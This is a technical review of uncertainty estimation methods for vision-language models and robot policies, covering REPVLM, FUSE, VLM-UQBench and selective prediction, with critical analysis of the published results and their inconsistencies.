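Which view is more useful depends on the decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to make a prediction. The same applies to a system that decides whether to withhold an answer, because it needs the probability of an error whether the cause is a blurred image, two similar breeds or a gap in training.

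The source of uncertainty does matter to developers choosing which examples to label next. In experiments reported by Bickford Smith and colleagues, BALD, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, led to better models than total entropy did. Total entropy can favour ambiguous examples whose labels improve the model little, even if the model is likely to get those examples wrong.

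## Does the density of embeddings track error better?

On CLIP, the density of embeddings has had a much more consistent relation to error than dropout in a head. But the relation is weak on ordinary photographs, and on SigLIP it broke down there. Ju and colleagues (2026) call their density method REPVLM. It treats an image as uncertain when few embeddings from a large collection of web images lie near its own:

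$$u(x) = -\log p(z \mid c)$$

Here z is the embedding, scaled to length 1, and c records whether it came from an image or a text. The density p comes from a proxy dataset of image-text pairs, because the encoder's full training data is either too large to use or not public.

### How REPVLM learns the density

REPVLM uses Riemannian flow matching, which trains a network to move points across the sphere. The points start out spread evenly, and by the end they should be distributed like real embeddings. Each training step draws a random starting point z₀, a real embedding z₁ and a time t between 0 and 1. The point then travels along the shortest route on the surface, called a geodesic:

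$$z_t = \frac{z_0\sin((1-t)\theta) + z_1\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}$$

The angle between the two ends is θ, and the velocity along this route has an exact formula:

$$u_t = \frac{\theta}{\sin\theta}\big(\cos(t\theta)\,z_1 - \cos((1-t)\theta)\,z_0\big)$$

The network receives the current point z_t, the time and the label c, and its loss is the squared difference between its output and u_t. Many routes pass near any given point on the sphere, so the network learns their average velocity there. Moving points at these average velocities turns the even spread into the distribution of the embeddings.

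The curved route matters because a random starting point in 512 dimensions is almost always nearly at a right angle to the embedding. A straight line between them would cut through the inside of the sphere, where no embedding can be, and its midpoint would be only about 0.71 from the centre. Ju and colleagues compared geodesics with straight lines on ImageNet, using the same uniform starting distribution for both. Among the most certain tenth of predictions, 73.3% were correct with geodesics and 71.6% with straight lines.

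To score a new image, REPVLM starts from its embedding and follows the velocities backwards to time 0. Along the way it adds up the divergence, which measures how fast neighbouring points move apart:

$$\log p_1(z \mid c) = \log p_0 - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v_t(z_t, c)\,dt$$

The starting density p₀ is the same everywhere, so only the integral affects the ranking. On a circle, for example, p₀ is 1/(2π), or about 0.16. If the flow squeezes the points around an embedding into a tenth of their original space, the integral is −2.3 and the density there rises to 1.6.

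REPVLM approximates the integral in five steps. At each step, it estimates the divergence from a single random direction, because computing it exactly would take one backpropagation pass per coordinate. It then moves the point back by a fifth of the total time and rescales it to length 1. Ju and colleagues estimate that this adds 0.55 billion operations per image, about 6% of what the encoder uses.

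### From density to epistemic uncertainty

Formally, epistemic uncertainty concerns how much an embedding varies across plausible encoder weights, which a density does not measure directly. Ju and colleagues connect the two through three links and state how well supported each one is.

They derive the first link. If the embedding changes approximately linearly with the weights, then

$$U_{\text{ep}}(x) \approx \operatorname{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\Sigma_\theta\,J(x)^{\top}\big)$$

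where Σ_θ is the covariance of the plausible weights and the Jacobian J(x) describes how strongly the embedding of x responds to small changes in them. A larger response then means more uncertainty.

The second link is that the response is small for images that resemble much of the training data. Its only mathematical support is that the gradient of the loss averages to zero at the end of training. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't determine the response for any single image. If two equally common images have gradients that cancel, their average is zero however large their Jacobians are, so the link also assumes that encoders behave smoothly.

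The second link leaves out another way that training data can reduce uncertainty. In BayesVLM, the size of the Jacobian depends only on the length of the image's feature vector, so more training images of the same kind lower the uncertainty by shrinking Σ_θ. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler argument closer to this. A model that estimates its output from nearby training examples has a variance of roughly 1/(n·p(x)), where n is the size of the training set, so ten times as many neighbours means a tenth of the variance. The paper presents this as an analogy, since CLIP doesn't average neighbours.

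The third link, that common kinds of image end up in dense parts of the embedding space, is an assumption, and Ju and colleagues call proving it an open problem. The number of dimensions is a reason to doubt it, because density depends on how widely the encoder spreads a type of image as well as on how common that type is. Suppose the training data contains equally many dogs and teapots, but the encoder spreads the teapots over a region that is 1% wider in each of the sphere's 511 directions. The teapots' density is then lower by a factor of 1.01⁵¹¹, or about 160, so a 1% difference in spread can outweigh a hundredfold difference in frequency.

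The assumption also fails when CLIP embeds a photograph of a wolf among photographs of dogs, because density is high there and the photograph therefore gets a low uncertainty.

### Four simpler scores

Ju and colleagues also tested four cheaper scores, which other researchers had mostly developed for other purposes.

The embedding norm is the length of the embedding before it is scaled to length 1. A longer embedding counts as more certain, and measuring the norm requires no proxy dataset. Scaling discards the norm, so no density on the sphere can include it.

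Conformity is the average cosine similarity between an embedding and all the others in a dataset. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) shows that cosine similarity to the dataset's mean vector is an accurate substitute. Ranking by conformity is the same as ranking by the density of a single von Mises-Fisher distribution around that mean. Ju and colleagues treat high conformity as a sign of confidence. But Levi and Gilboa associate frequent concepts with greater uncertainty, because captions of those concepts more often fit several images that training counts as mismatches.

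*Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* (Betser, Levi and Gilboa, 2025) shifts and stretches CLIP's embedding space so that every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If the whitened embeddings are close to a standard normal distribution, the log-density of an embedding w is approximately −½‖w‖² plus a constant, so a longer embedding is less likely and counts as more uncertain.

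The Gaussian mixture model adds up several Gaussian distributions fitted to the proxy embeddings in ordinary space, without regard to the sphere.

### Results on CLIP

The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/32 with Conceptual Captions as the proxy. Each cell gives the rejection-level S, followed by the percentage accuracy of the most certain tenth of predictions. The second column gives a limit on the accuracy before rejection, by the same reasoning as in the ProbVLM comparison. This is an upper limit for every score with an S above 0.65.

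| Benchmark | Full accuracy is below | REPVLM | Embedding norm | Conformity | Whitened CLIP | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.2 | 0.99, 73.3 | 0.81, 67.2 | 0.99, 70.4 | 0.76, 67.4 | 0.36, 65.8 |
| Food101 | 87.8 | 1.00, 90.4 | 1.00, 93.4 | 1.00, 91.7 | 0.97, 90.7 | −0.48, 82.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 1.00, 87.3 | 0.95, 80.6 | 0.89, 80.4 | 0.97, 82.9 | 0.80, 81.2 |
| ObjectNet | 55.9 | 1.00, 74.6 | 1.00, 67.6 | 1.00, 69.3 | 1.00, 71.4 | 0.97, 58.5 |
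| ImageNet-R | 75.9 | 1.00, 88.5 | 0.43, 75.5 | 1.00, 78.8 | 0.84, 79.2 | 0.99, 78.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.1 | 1.00, 65.6 | 1.00, 66.4 | 1.00, 67.2 | 1.00, 66.1 | −0.99, 46.9 |

REPVLM's S was at least 0.988 on every benchmark with all three proxy datasets, and it hardly varied between seeds. No other score was as consistent. Conformity's S fell to 0.04 on CIFAR-100 with DataComp, and the Gaussian mixture's fell to −1.00 on ImageNet-Sketch with LAION, where accuracy was only 43.4% on the tenth of images with the lowest uncertainty.

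The gains in accuracy differ much more than the values of S. Rejecting 90% of the predictions raised accuracy by at least 18 points on ObjectNet and at least 12 on ImageNet-R, but probably by only about 7 on ImageNet. ProbVLM's rankings had little relation to error on ImageNet and gave 66.1% to 67.0% accuracy after 90% rejection, so the accuracy on all predictions was probably about 66%. REPVLM's most certain tenth was 73.3% correct, so its error rate was only about a fifth lower than that of the full set.

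A rough calculation suggests that REPVLM's uncertainty score only weakly separates right from wrong predictions. If the scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, an accuracy of 66% overall and 73.3% on the most certain tenth implies an AUROC of about 0.55. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of about 0.81 on ImageNet with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which under the same assumption would make the most certain tenth about 96% correct. The estimate uses only one point on REPVLM's curve, and the softmax figure comes from a different CLIP checkpoint, but neither is likely to account for so large a gap. Like the 2026 comparison, the GeoFlowVLM paper by Nautiyal and colleagues leaves out softmax confidence.

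The test of integration steps again shows how little S reveals. With one step instead of five, S on ImageNet was still 0.990, but the accuracy of the most certain tenth fell from 73.7% to 69.4%.

On the larger ViT-L/14, REPVLM and the embedding norm, which needs no training, both had an S of 1.00 in all 18 combinations of benchmark and proxy. The norm matched or beat REPVLM's accuracy on the most certain tenth in seven of the 18, but on ImageNet REPVLM reached 88.5%, compared with 84.5% for the norm and 87.7% for conformity.

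### Does a better density give a better ranking?

Ju and colleagues argue that the scores that estimate the density better rank higher, with REPVLM first, whitened CLIP and conformity roughly tied for second, and the Gaussian mixture last. They conclude that density is what matters for epistemic uncertainty. But they do not report how well any of the models fits held-out embeddings, and the order isn't what we would expect from fit alone. A mixture of several Gaussians can describe more complicated distributions than the single peak that conformity assumes, yet it did far worse.

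The whitened CLIP results on ViT-L/14 are also suspect. They are identical to three decimal places for all three proxies, which should not happen if the whitening matrix was computed from the proxy data. The scores are poor, with an S of 0.15 on ImageNet and −0.96 on ImageNet-Sketch. A whitening matrix from another dataset or encoder could explain both the matching values and the poor scores.

Nautiyal and colleagues measured fit and found that their newer model, GeoFlowVLM, gave held-out image embeddings a much higher density than REPVLM did on both encoders. Yet when they used density to distinguish web images from those in five classification datasets with CLIP ViT-H/14, REPVLM had the higher AUROC on four of the five. They explain that this task depends on the contrast between densities rather than their level.

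The size of the proxy dataset also hardly matters, which would be surprising if the score measured what the encoder has learned about particular subjects. On ImageNet, the most certain tenth was 73.3% correct when REPVLM trained on 50,000 pairs and 73.8% when it trained on a million. The subject in the earlier example, with 8,000 training pairs, would appear on average only 0.2 times in a sample of 50,000, so the density cannot reflect how well the encoder has learned it. The density more likely reflects broad features of the embedding space, such as closeness to the centre of the image embeddings, which would explain why conformity often performs nearly as well as REPVLM.

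### The predicted class

Ju and colleagues describe the score as the density of a single embedding. According to Nautiyal and colleagues, however, REPVLM's code for selective prediction adds the negative log-density of the predicted class's text to that of the image:

$$u = -\log p(z_{\text{image}}) - \log p(z_{\text{class}})$$

The published results therefore depend on the answer as well as the image. Neither paper states whether the simpler scores in the 2026 comparison included the same addition.

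GeoFlowVLM replaces the second term with −log p(z_class | z_image), which is high when the training data rarely pairs such an image with such a text. Nautiyal and colleagues tested it on two encoders and five of the six benchmarks (all but ImageNet-Sketch), with a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. Its most certain tenth of predictions was more accurate than REPVLM's in all ten combinations of encoder and benchmark, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. For one trained model on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-H/14, 81.4% of the most certain tenth were correct when predictions were ranked by the image term alone, and 83.6% when they were ranked by both terms.

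The second term partly measures how common the class name is. Across 928 ImageNet classes, its average per class had a rank correlation of −0.59 with the number of training captions containing the name. Uncommon names such as "Walker hound" often belong to classes with close look-alikes, so the term could help detect errors even if it doesn't measure how well the encoder represents the image. That would fit the ablation in *ViLU*.

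### The failure on SigLIP

The density scores became much less reliable when Ju and colleagues applied them to SigLIP. The table shows S with Conceptual Captions, DataComp and LAION as the proxy, in that order. The embedding norm has one value because it doesn't use a proxy.

| Benchmark | REPVLM | Conformity | Whitened CLIP | Gaussian mixture | Embedding norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.69, 0.57, −0.29 | −0.95, 0.96, 0.94 | −1.00, −0.23, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 1.00 |
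| Food101 | 0.94, 0.99, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −1.00, −0.59, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.92, 0.86, 0.79 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, −0.16, −0.95 | −0.75, −1.00, −0.84 | −0.59 |
| ObjectNet | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −1.00, −0.35, −1.00 | −0.99, 0.03, −0.67 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | −1.00, 0.46, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 1.00 |
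| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.99, 0.99 | −0.99, −0.94, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 0.99 |

On ImageNet, the tenth of predictions that REPVLM rated most certain was 78.9%, 77.9% and 78.3% correct with the three proxies. Conformity's results imply that accuracy across all predictions was between 77.1% and 80.2%, so rejecting the other 90% raised or lowered accuracy by little more than two points at most. REPVLM's score therefore had almost no relation to error here, and its changes of sign reflect small differences. The Gaussian mixture showed a larger reversal, as its most certain tenth was only 66.7% to 68.8% correct, which is less accurate than the full set.

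The embedding norm did best on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy to 86.3%, but it had the wrong sign on CIFAR-100. It had also been weak on ImageNet-R with ViT-B/32, so one could not have known in advance to choose it for SigLIP on ImageNet.

Some of REPVLM's SigLIP values need caution. Its S values of 0.573 and −0.290 on ImageNet and 0.863 and 0.790 on CIFAR-100 don't match any value on the grid for ten rejection levels, unlike the other entries that did not vary between seeds. Two CIFAR-100 results also contradict each other. REPVLM with DataComp had an S of 0.86 and ended at 69.7% accuracy, which implies that accuracy on all predictions was below 69.7%. Whitened CLIP with LAION had an S of −0.95 and ended at 72.5%, which implies that accuracy on all predictions was above 72.5%. Both methods ranked the same predictions, so at least one entry must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

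The failure on ImageNet itself is probably real, because Nautiyal and colleagues found it again with another SigLIP model. REPVLM's S was negative on ImageNet and 0.76 on Food101, but 1.00 on ImageNet-R. ProbVLM did better than REPVLM on ImageNet this time, with 83.5% of its most certain tenth correct, against 79.7% for REPVLM. ProbVLM also had a term for the predicted class in this test. All five of REPVLM's developers took part in the retest, so it isn't independent, but they had no reason to want this result.

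### Is texture the cause?

Ju and colleagues attribute the failure to SigLIP's training. Newer versions are trained not only to match images and texts but also on other objectives, including one that rewards detail in small patches of the image. In their view, this puts texture information into the embedding, so density no longer depends only on meaning. Drawings and oddly placed objects are unusual in both texture and meaning, and still get a low density. On ordinary photographs, most errors come from confusion between similar classes, and differences in texture hide whatever relation remains between density and error.

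The retest weakens the first part of this explanation. Nautiyal and colleagues used the original SigLIP instead of SigLIP 2, and REPVLM still failed on ImageNet, even though Google trained the original with the pairwise sigmoid loss alone. The extra objectives may make the problem worse, but it also occurs without them.

Conformity's results suggest that the proxy dataset is another cause. Its S on ImageNet was −0.95 with Conceptual Captions and 0.96 with DataComp. Only the mean vector changed between the two cases, while the encoder, the photographs and any texture in the embeddings stayed the same. The proxies may also suit SigLIP less well than CLIP, because SigLIP was trained on Google's own WebLI dataset rather than LAION-2B.

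The loss function could contribute too. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026) reports that the type of loss used to train CLIP produces almost exactly Gaussian features. SigLIP uses a different loss, so a Gaussian may describe its embeddings less well. This might explain whitened CLIP's many reversals on SigLIP, but not REPVLM's failure, because REPVLM doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution.

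The second part of the explanation, about confusion between similar classes, has better support. In the retest, REPVLM's density separated ImageNet photographs from web images about as well on SigLIP (AUROC 0.74) as on CLIP (0.72). It still measured how unusual a photograph was compared with the proxy, but SigLIP was no more likely to misclassify unusual photographs than typical ones. Even so, the embedding norm's result on ImageNet shows that a score can track these errors.

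No one has measured the effect of texture directly. Researchers could change the texture of photographs while keeping the objects recognisable, then check whether the density changes more on SigLIP than on CLIP. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the proxy, they could train one encoder with each loss on the same pairs, then fit the density to those pairs.

### Rarity and ignorance

Ju and colleagues warn that a density-based score like REPVLM's would mark a rare kind of image as uncertain even if the encoder handles it well, as with the unusual teapots in the earlier example. They propose using the score to clean web datasets, and show that the most uncertain images and texts include heavily blurred pictures and nonsense. Their main concern is fairness, because automatic removal could also discard valid pictures of groups that appear rarely in the data. They recommend that people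 review such examples instead.

The proxy adds a second kind of confusion, because an image can be rare in the proxy but common in the encoder's training data. Nautiyal and colleagues state that their score measures distance from the proxy, not from the data used to train the encoder. A developer who fits REPVLM to Conceptual Captions and applies it to medical scans would get high uncertainty for nearly all of them, even if the encoder had been trained on millions of scans.

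## What happens in models that generate text or control robots?

The classification results don't carry over directly to models that write sentences or move a robot arm, because these models have no fixed list of classes. A multimodal chat model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose it answers "dog" with probability 0.40, "a dog" with 0.35 and "wolf" with 0.25. The most probable wording has a probability of only 0.40, although the model is 75% sure of the animal. Researchers therefore often sample several answers and measure how much they differ. For example, they compute semantic entropy by first grouping answers with the same meaning, which lowers the entropy here from 1.56 to 0.81 bits.

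Someone also has to decide which answers are right. If a benchmark requires an exact match, "Yankees" can count as an error when the reference answer is "New York Yankees". For robots, success is easier to see but less repeatable, since a robot can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next from the same starting position.

### How FUSE combines a head with sampled answers

In *FUSE*, Zhang and Carlone (2026) combine a probabilistic head with the diversity of sampled answers. They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, a chat model with a CLIP image encoder, on three sets of questions about images: VQAv2 (general questions), OKVQA (questions that require outside knowledge) and AdVQA (questions that people wrote to trick models).

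The aleatoric part uses the same kind of Gaussian process head as GroVE. It turns the CLIP embeddings of the image and the question into two distributions with covariance matrices Σ_I and Σ_T, and reduces them to one number:

$$s = \frac{1}{2D}\big(\log\det\Sigma_I + \log\det\Sigma_T\big)$$

D is the number of coordinates, and wider distributions give a larger s. FUSE treats the uncertainty u of a question as an unknown number with a normal distribution. Before the model answers, this normal distribution has mean m₀ = α₀ + β₀s and variance σ₀².

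For the part that Zhang and Carlone call epistemic, the chat model answers the question 50 times. FUSE takes the last hidden vector of each answer, stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix R and computes

$$V = \log\det(RR^{\top})$$

The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span, so it grows as the answers become more different. For two vectors of length 1, it is 0.19 if their cosine similarity is 0.9 and 0.75 if their cosine similarity is 0.5. The full version also gives more weight to answers with low token probabilities.

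FUSE assumes that V follows a normal distribution with mean a + nu and variance τ², where n is the number of answers and a and τ² have exact formulas. Bayes' rule then gives the combined estimate:

$$m_{\text{post}} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\,m_0 + \dfrac{n^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\dfrac{V-a}{n}}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \dfrac{n^2}{\tau^2}}$$

This is a weighted average of the head's estimate, m₀, and the estimate from the answers, (V − a)/n. The final score is this average plus a fixed multiple of the posterior standard deviation.

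### The head's score was reversed

The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. UMPIRE is an earlier method that also measures the weighted diversity of sampled answers. Length-normalised entropy uses only token probabilities.

| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| Answer diversity alone | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| FUSE, both parts | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
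| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.763 | 0.698 | 0.639 |

On all three datasets, the head's uncertainty was higher for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. This is the result in FUSE most relevant to probabilistic heads, although it concerns aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. On OKVQA, reversing the head's score would give an AUROC of 0.770, higher than FUSE's, without sampling any answers. Zhang and Carlone do not explain why uncertainty was higher for correct answers. One possible cause is that short questions such as "Is this a dog?" are vague as descriptions of an image but easy to answer.

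They also report positive correlations of 0.30 to 0.52 between the head's uncertainty and the error rate, after sorting the questions into bins. The AUROC is stronger evidence because it counts every question equally. If the bins contain very different numbers of questions, a few small bins can determine the sign of the correlation.

It is unclear why adding a reversed score improves the result. The regression could correct the direction with a negative β₀, but Zhang and Carlone do not report β₀. The formula gives the head little influence. LLaVA-1.5-13B has hidden vectors of 5,120 numbers, so with 50 answers τ² is about 0.02 and n²/τ² is about 127,000. For the head to contribute even 1% of the average, σ₀ would have to be below about 0.03, which seems too small for questions whose answers range from unanimous to widely scattered. The token-probability weights also nearly cancel, because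 *a* subtracts most of what they add to V. The posterior standard deviation is the same for every question, so adding it cannot change the ranking.

Under the published formulas, FUSE should rank questions almost exactly as unweighted answer diversity does, so its reported advantage must come from a difference between the formulas and the code, or from variation between runs. Removing the posterior standard deviation should leave the AUROC unchanged, but the version without it scored 0.003 to 0.004 lower, so variation between runs may be about that large. FUSE's gain over answer diversity alone is larger, at 0.015 to 0.033, but it is weak evidence that the head contributes useful information.

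Answer diversity outperformed length-normalised entropy by 0.05 to 0.12, but semantic entropy by only 0.01 to 0.03. It is doubtful that answer diversity measures epistemic uncertainty, since all 50 answers come from the same weights and could still vary if the model had nothing left to learn. It is therefore a different kind of estimator from dropout in a probabilistic head, and its success provides little evidence about such heads.

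FUSE also fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Asked what year a plane was made, LLaVA confidently but wrongly answered "1940", and FUSE gave an uncertainty of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question about the calories in a meal, all five answers that Zhang and Carlone show were "1000", which was also wrong, and the uncertainty was 0.10.

### Does uncertainty rise when a flawed input causes an error?

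Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested this directly. They asked chat models questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, for which the right answers are known. They then damaged the image, for example with blur or noise, or the question, with typos or shuffled words, and asked again. Their main measure is a correlation across questions:

$$\text{HCC} = \operatorname{corr}(U_{\text{damaged}} - U_{\text{clean}},\; H)$$

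U is the uncertainty score, and H is 1 if the damage changed a right answer to a wrong one and 0 otherwise. A positive value means uncertainty rose more when the damage caused an error.

The correlation was significantly positive in 693 of 1,902 combinations of score, model, type of damage and type of question, and significantly negative in 115. When Wang and colleagues used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, the median correlation was 0.15. Many combinations were inconclusive, since 597 of them contained fewer than ten damage-induced errors. The change in uncertainty detected these errors with a median AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the uncertainty of the damaged input alone. The second figure matters more for a system that only has to detect errors, because it normally has no clean version for comparison.

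Even these modest results may overstate how well the scores work. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 80% of the changes from right to wrong involved answers cut off by an output limit. Excluding these answers lowered the median AUROC of the change in uncertainty from 0.66 to 0.50.

Answer length caused a similar problem in a separate test of separating low-quality photographs from clean ones in VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of the questions about low-quality photographs but 3% of those about clean ones, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. After the researchers controlled for length, the best score based on sampled answers reached only 0.67.

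In the VizWiz test, some uncertainty scores were usually lower for flawed inputs. One came from Dropout Decoding, a method that masks some of the image tokens. Its measure of token disagreement had AUROCs of 0.23 to 0.35 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method's token entropy had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.81.

Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark for uncertainty that comes from the input, not epistemic uncertainty, and none of its scores comes from a probabilistic head on CLIP embeddings. It therefore cannot show whether an epistemic score adds anything to simpler ones. It is mainly relevant to how researchers test such scores, since a comparison without a length baseline can make a score look better than it is.

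### A head that measures how well demonstrations cover a situation

A vision-language-action policy is a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Many of these policies turn random noise into a movement by flow matching, the technique behind REPVLM, so they don't give the chosen movement a probability that could serve as a confidence score.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, add a head to a frozen policy called SmolVLA. It compares the embedding z of the current situation with the embeddings Z of situations from the training demonstrations:

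$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The kernel k measures similarity, ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, K contains the similarities between the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty is the variance of a Gaussian process. With one demonstration and λ = 0.001, it is 0.001 for an identical situation, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5. Adding demonstrations never raises the uncertainty.

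This head resembles REPVLM's density more than ProbVLM's dropout variance, because it measures how unfamiliar an embedding is. It also avoids the problem of a proxy dataset, since it uses the policy's own demonstrations. (It does not cover the web data on which developers trained the policy's vision-language part.)

The tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. One version of the head, KV-CTX, takes its input from the vision-language part of SmolVLA, and another, KV-DEC, takes its input from the part that generates movements. The main competing method, velocity-field disagreement, comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). It involves training two policies and measuring how much their movements differ during flow matching.

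The table's first column is the Spearman correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate, so a positive value is good. The other two columns show how well the score at the start of an attempt predicts failure within the same task.

| Score | Correlation across tasks | AUROC within tasks, ordinary starts | AUROC within tasks, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
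| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Entropy of sampled movements | 0.43 | Near or below 0.5 | Not tested |
| Token entropy | −0.09 | Near or below 0.5 | Not tested |
| Token perplexity | −0.14 | Near or below 0.5 | Not tested |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The values of 0.5 in the last row follow from the fact that the number of demonstrations is the same for every attempt at a task.)

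The epistemic scores predicted which tasks would fail much better than the entropy-based scores, two of which correlated slightly in the wrong direction. But counting the demonstrations for each task worked at least as well. Before the researchers added more demonstrations, SmolVLA's training data covered only three of the ten tasks, and the model nearly always failed the other seven. A score could correlate highly with failure just by separating these two groups. Keller and colleagues therefore recommend using the demonstration count as a baseline.

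Predicting failure within a task was harder. After further training, about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting state, so no score based on that state could predict it. The AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.61 are low partly because of this chance variation in the robot's movements.

The last column comes from separate policies trained on all ten tasks. Keller and colleagues altered the starting conditions without changing the correct movements, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. Success fell from 79% to 58%, and all three epistemic scores predicted failure much better than before. This test didn't include the entropy-based scores, so it doesn't show how much the heads add to them when inputs are altered.

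Unfamiliar inputs did not always cause failure. KV-DEC detected some changes almost perfectly, but the effects of those changes ranged from a drop in success of less than 20 percentage points to total failure. Mild image noise made the wrist camera's images look unfamiliar but caused no observed loss of success. KV-CTX detected a 3 cm error in the robot's reported position no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

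The scores also helped choose new demonstrations. After 75 requests, success reached 65.7% with KV-CTX and 54.7% with random selection. Part of this gain may have come from avoiding duplicates, because KV-CTX never requested a demonstration twice.

### Changing the policy's weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimate epistemic uncertainty without a head. They add small random changes to the weight matrices in many layers of a policy called π₀.₅:

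$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}B^{(k)\top}$$

W₀ is the trained matrix, d_in is its input size, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. The original policy and four altered versions each propose movements from the same starting noise, and the method uses the variance among their proposals as its measure of uncertainty. It is therefore closer to dropout in the encoder than to ProbVLM.

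For comparison, Lee and Har kept the weights fixed and varied the starting noise. They regard the resulting spread as mainly aleatoric, whereas Zhang and Carlone call the spread of answers sampled from a fixed model epistemic. The two papers' results for "epistemic uncertainty" are therefore not comparable.

In 6,000 simulated attempts under 12 kinds of changed conditions, the average AUROC for predicting failure was 0.866 with altered weights and 0.814 with sampled movements. Altering the weights did better in all 12 conditions, which is good evidence that it adds information. A simpler score, the entropy of sampled hand positions, averaged 0.843 and did better than altered weights in six of the 12 conditions. But when the researchers moved the objects in one group of tasks, the simpler score fell to 0.428, while altered weights reached 0.640.

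These AUROCs are not directly comparable with those of Keller and colleagues, who scored only the start of each attempt. Lee and Har used the highest uncertainty during the whole attempt, and failed attempts usually last longer because they continue until a time limit. If a failed attempt contains twice as many independent scores as a successful one, even random scores would give an AUROC of 0.67. A baseline using only attempt length would show how much this affects their AUROCs, but Lee and Har do not report one.

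A real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup was tested on a black one. Over 50 attempts, the uncertainty score from altering the policy's weights predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.862. A novelty detector, which measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are, reached 0.948. In a separate set of 30 attempts with the green cup, the score's AUROC was 0.75 with weaker weight changes (σ = 0.1) but 0.40 with stronger ones (σ = 0.3), so at the higher strength the score tended to be higher for successful attempts. That set had only ten failures, so the reversal could be due to chance, but developers would still need labelled failures to choose a suitable strength.

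## What does a weak or negative correlation do to selective prediction?

If uncertainty correlates only weakly with error, a selective system withholds many right answers to avoid a few wrong ones. A negative correlation makes it worse than withholding at random. Developers can use labelled data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, but this doesn't improve how the score ranks the predictions.

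### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f predicts a class, and the selection function g(x) is 1 if the system gives the answer for input x and 0 if it withholds it. In this notation, coverage φ and selective risk R, the error rate among the answers given, are

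$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, 70% of them correct, and the system withholds the more uncertain half. Coverage is 0.5 in every row of this table, but risk ranges from 0.10 to 0.38.

| Uncertainty score | Accuracy of the 5,000 answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
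|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to error (random withholding) | 70% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Weak | 72% | 1,400 | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| Strong | 90% | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Reversed | 62% | 1,900 | 1,100 | 3,900 |

Withholding by the weak score avoids only 100 more errors than random withholding, and the system still loses 3,400 right answers. If the scores of right and wrong predictions follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC is about 0.53 for the weak score, 0.83 for the strong one and 0.37 for the reversed one. Softmax confidence on CLIP has an AUROC of about 0.81 on ImageNet, which is close to that of the strong score. The rough estimate for REPVLM on ImageNet is 0.55, close to that of the weak score.

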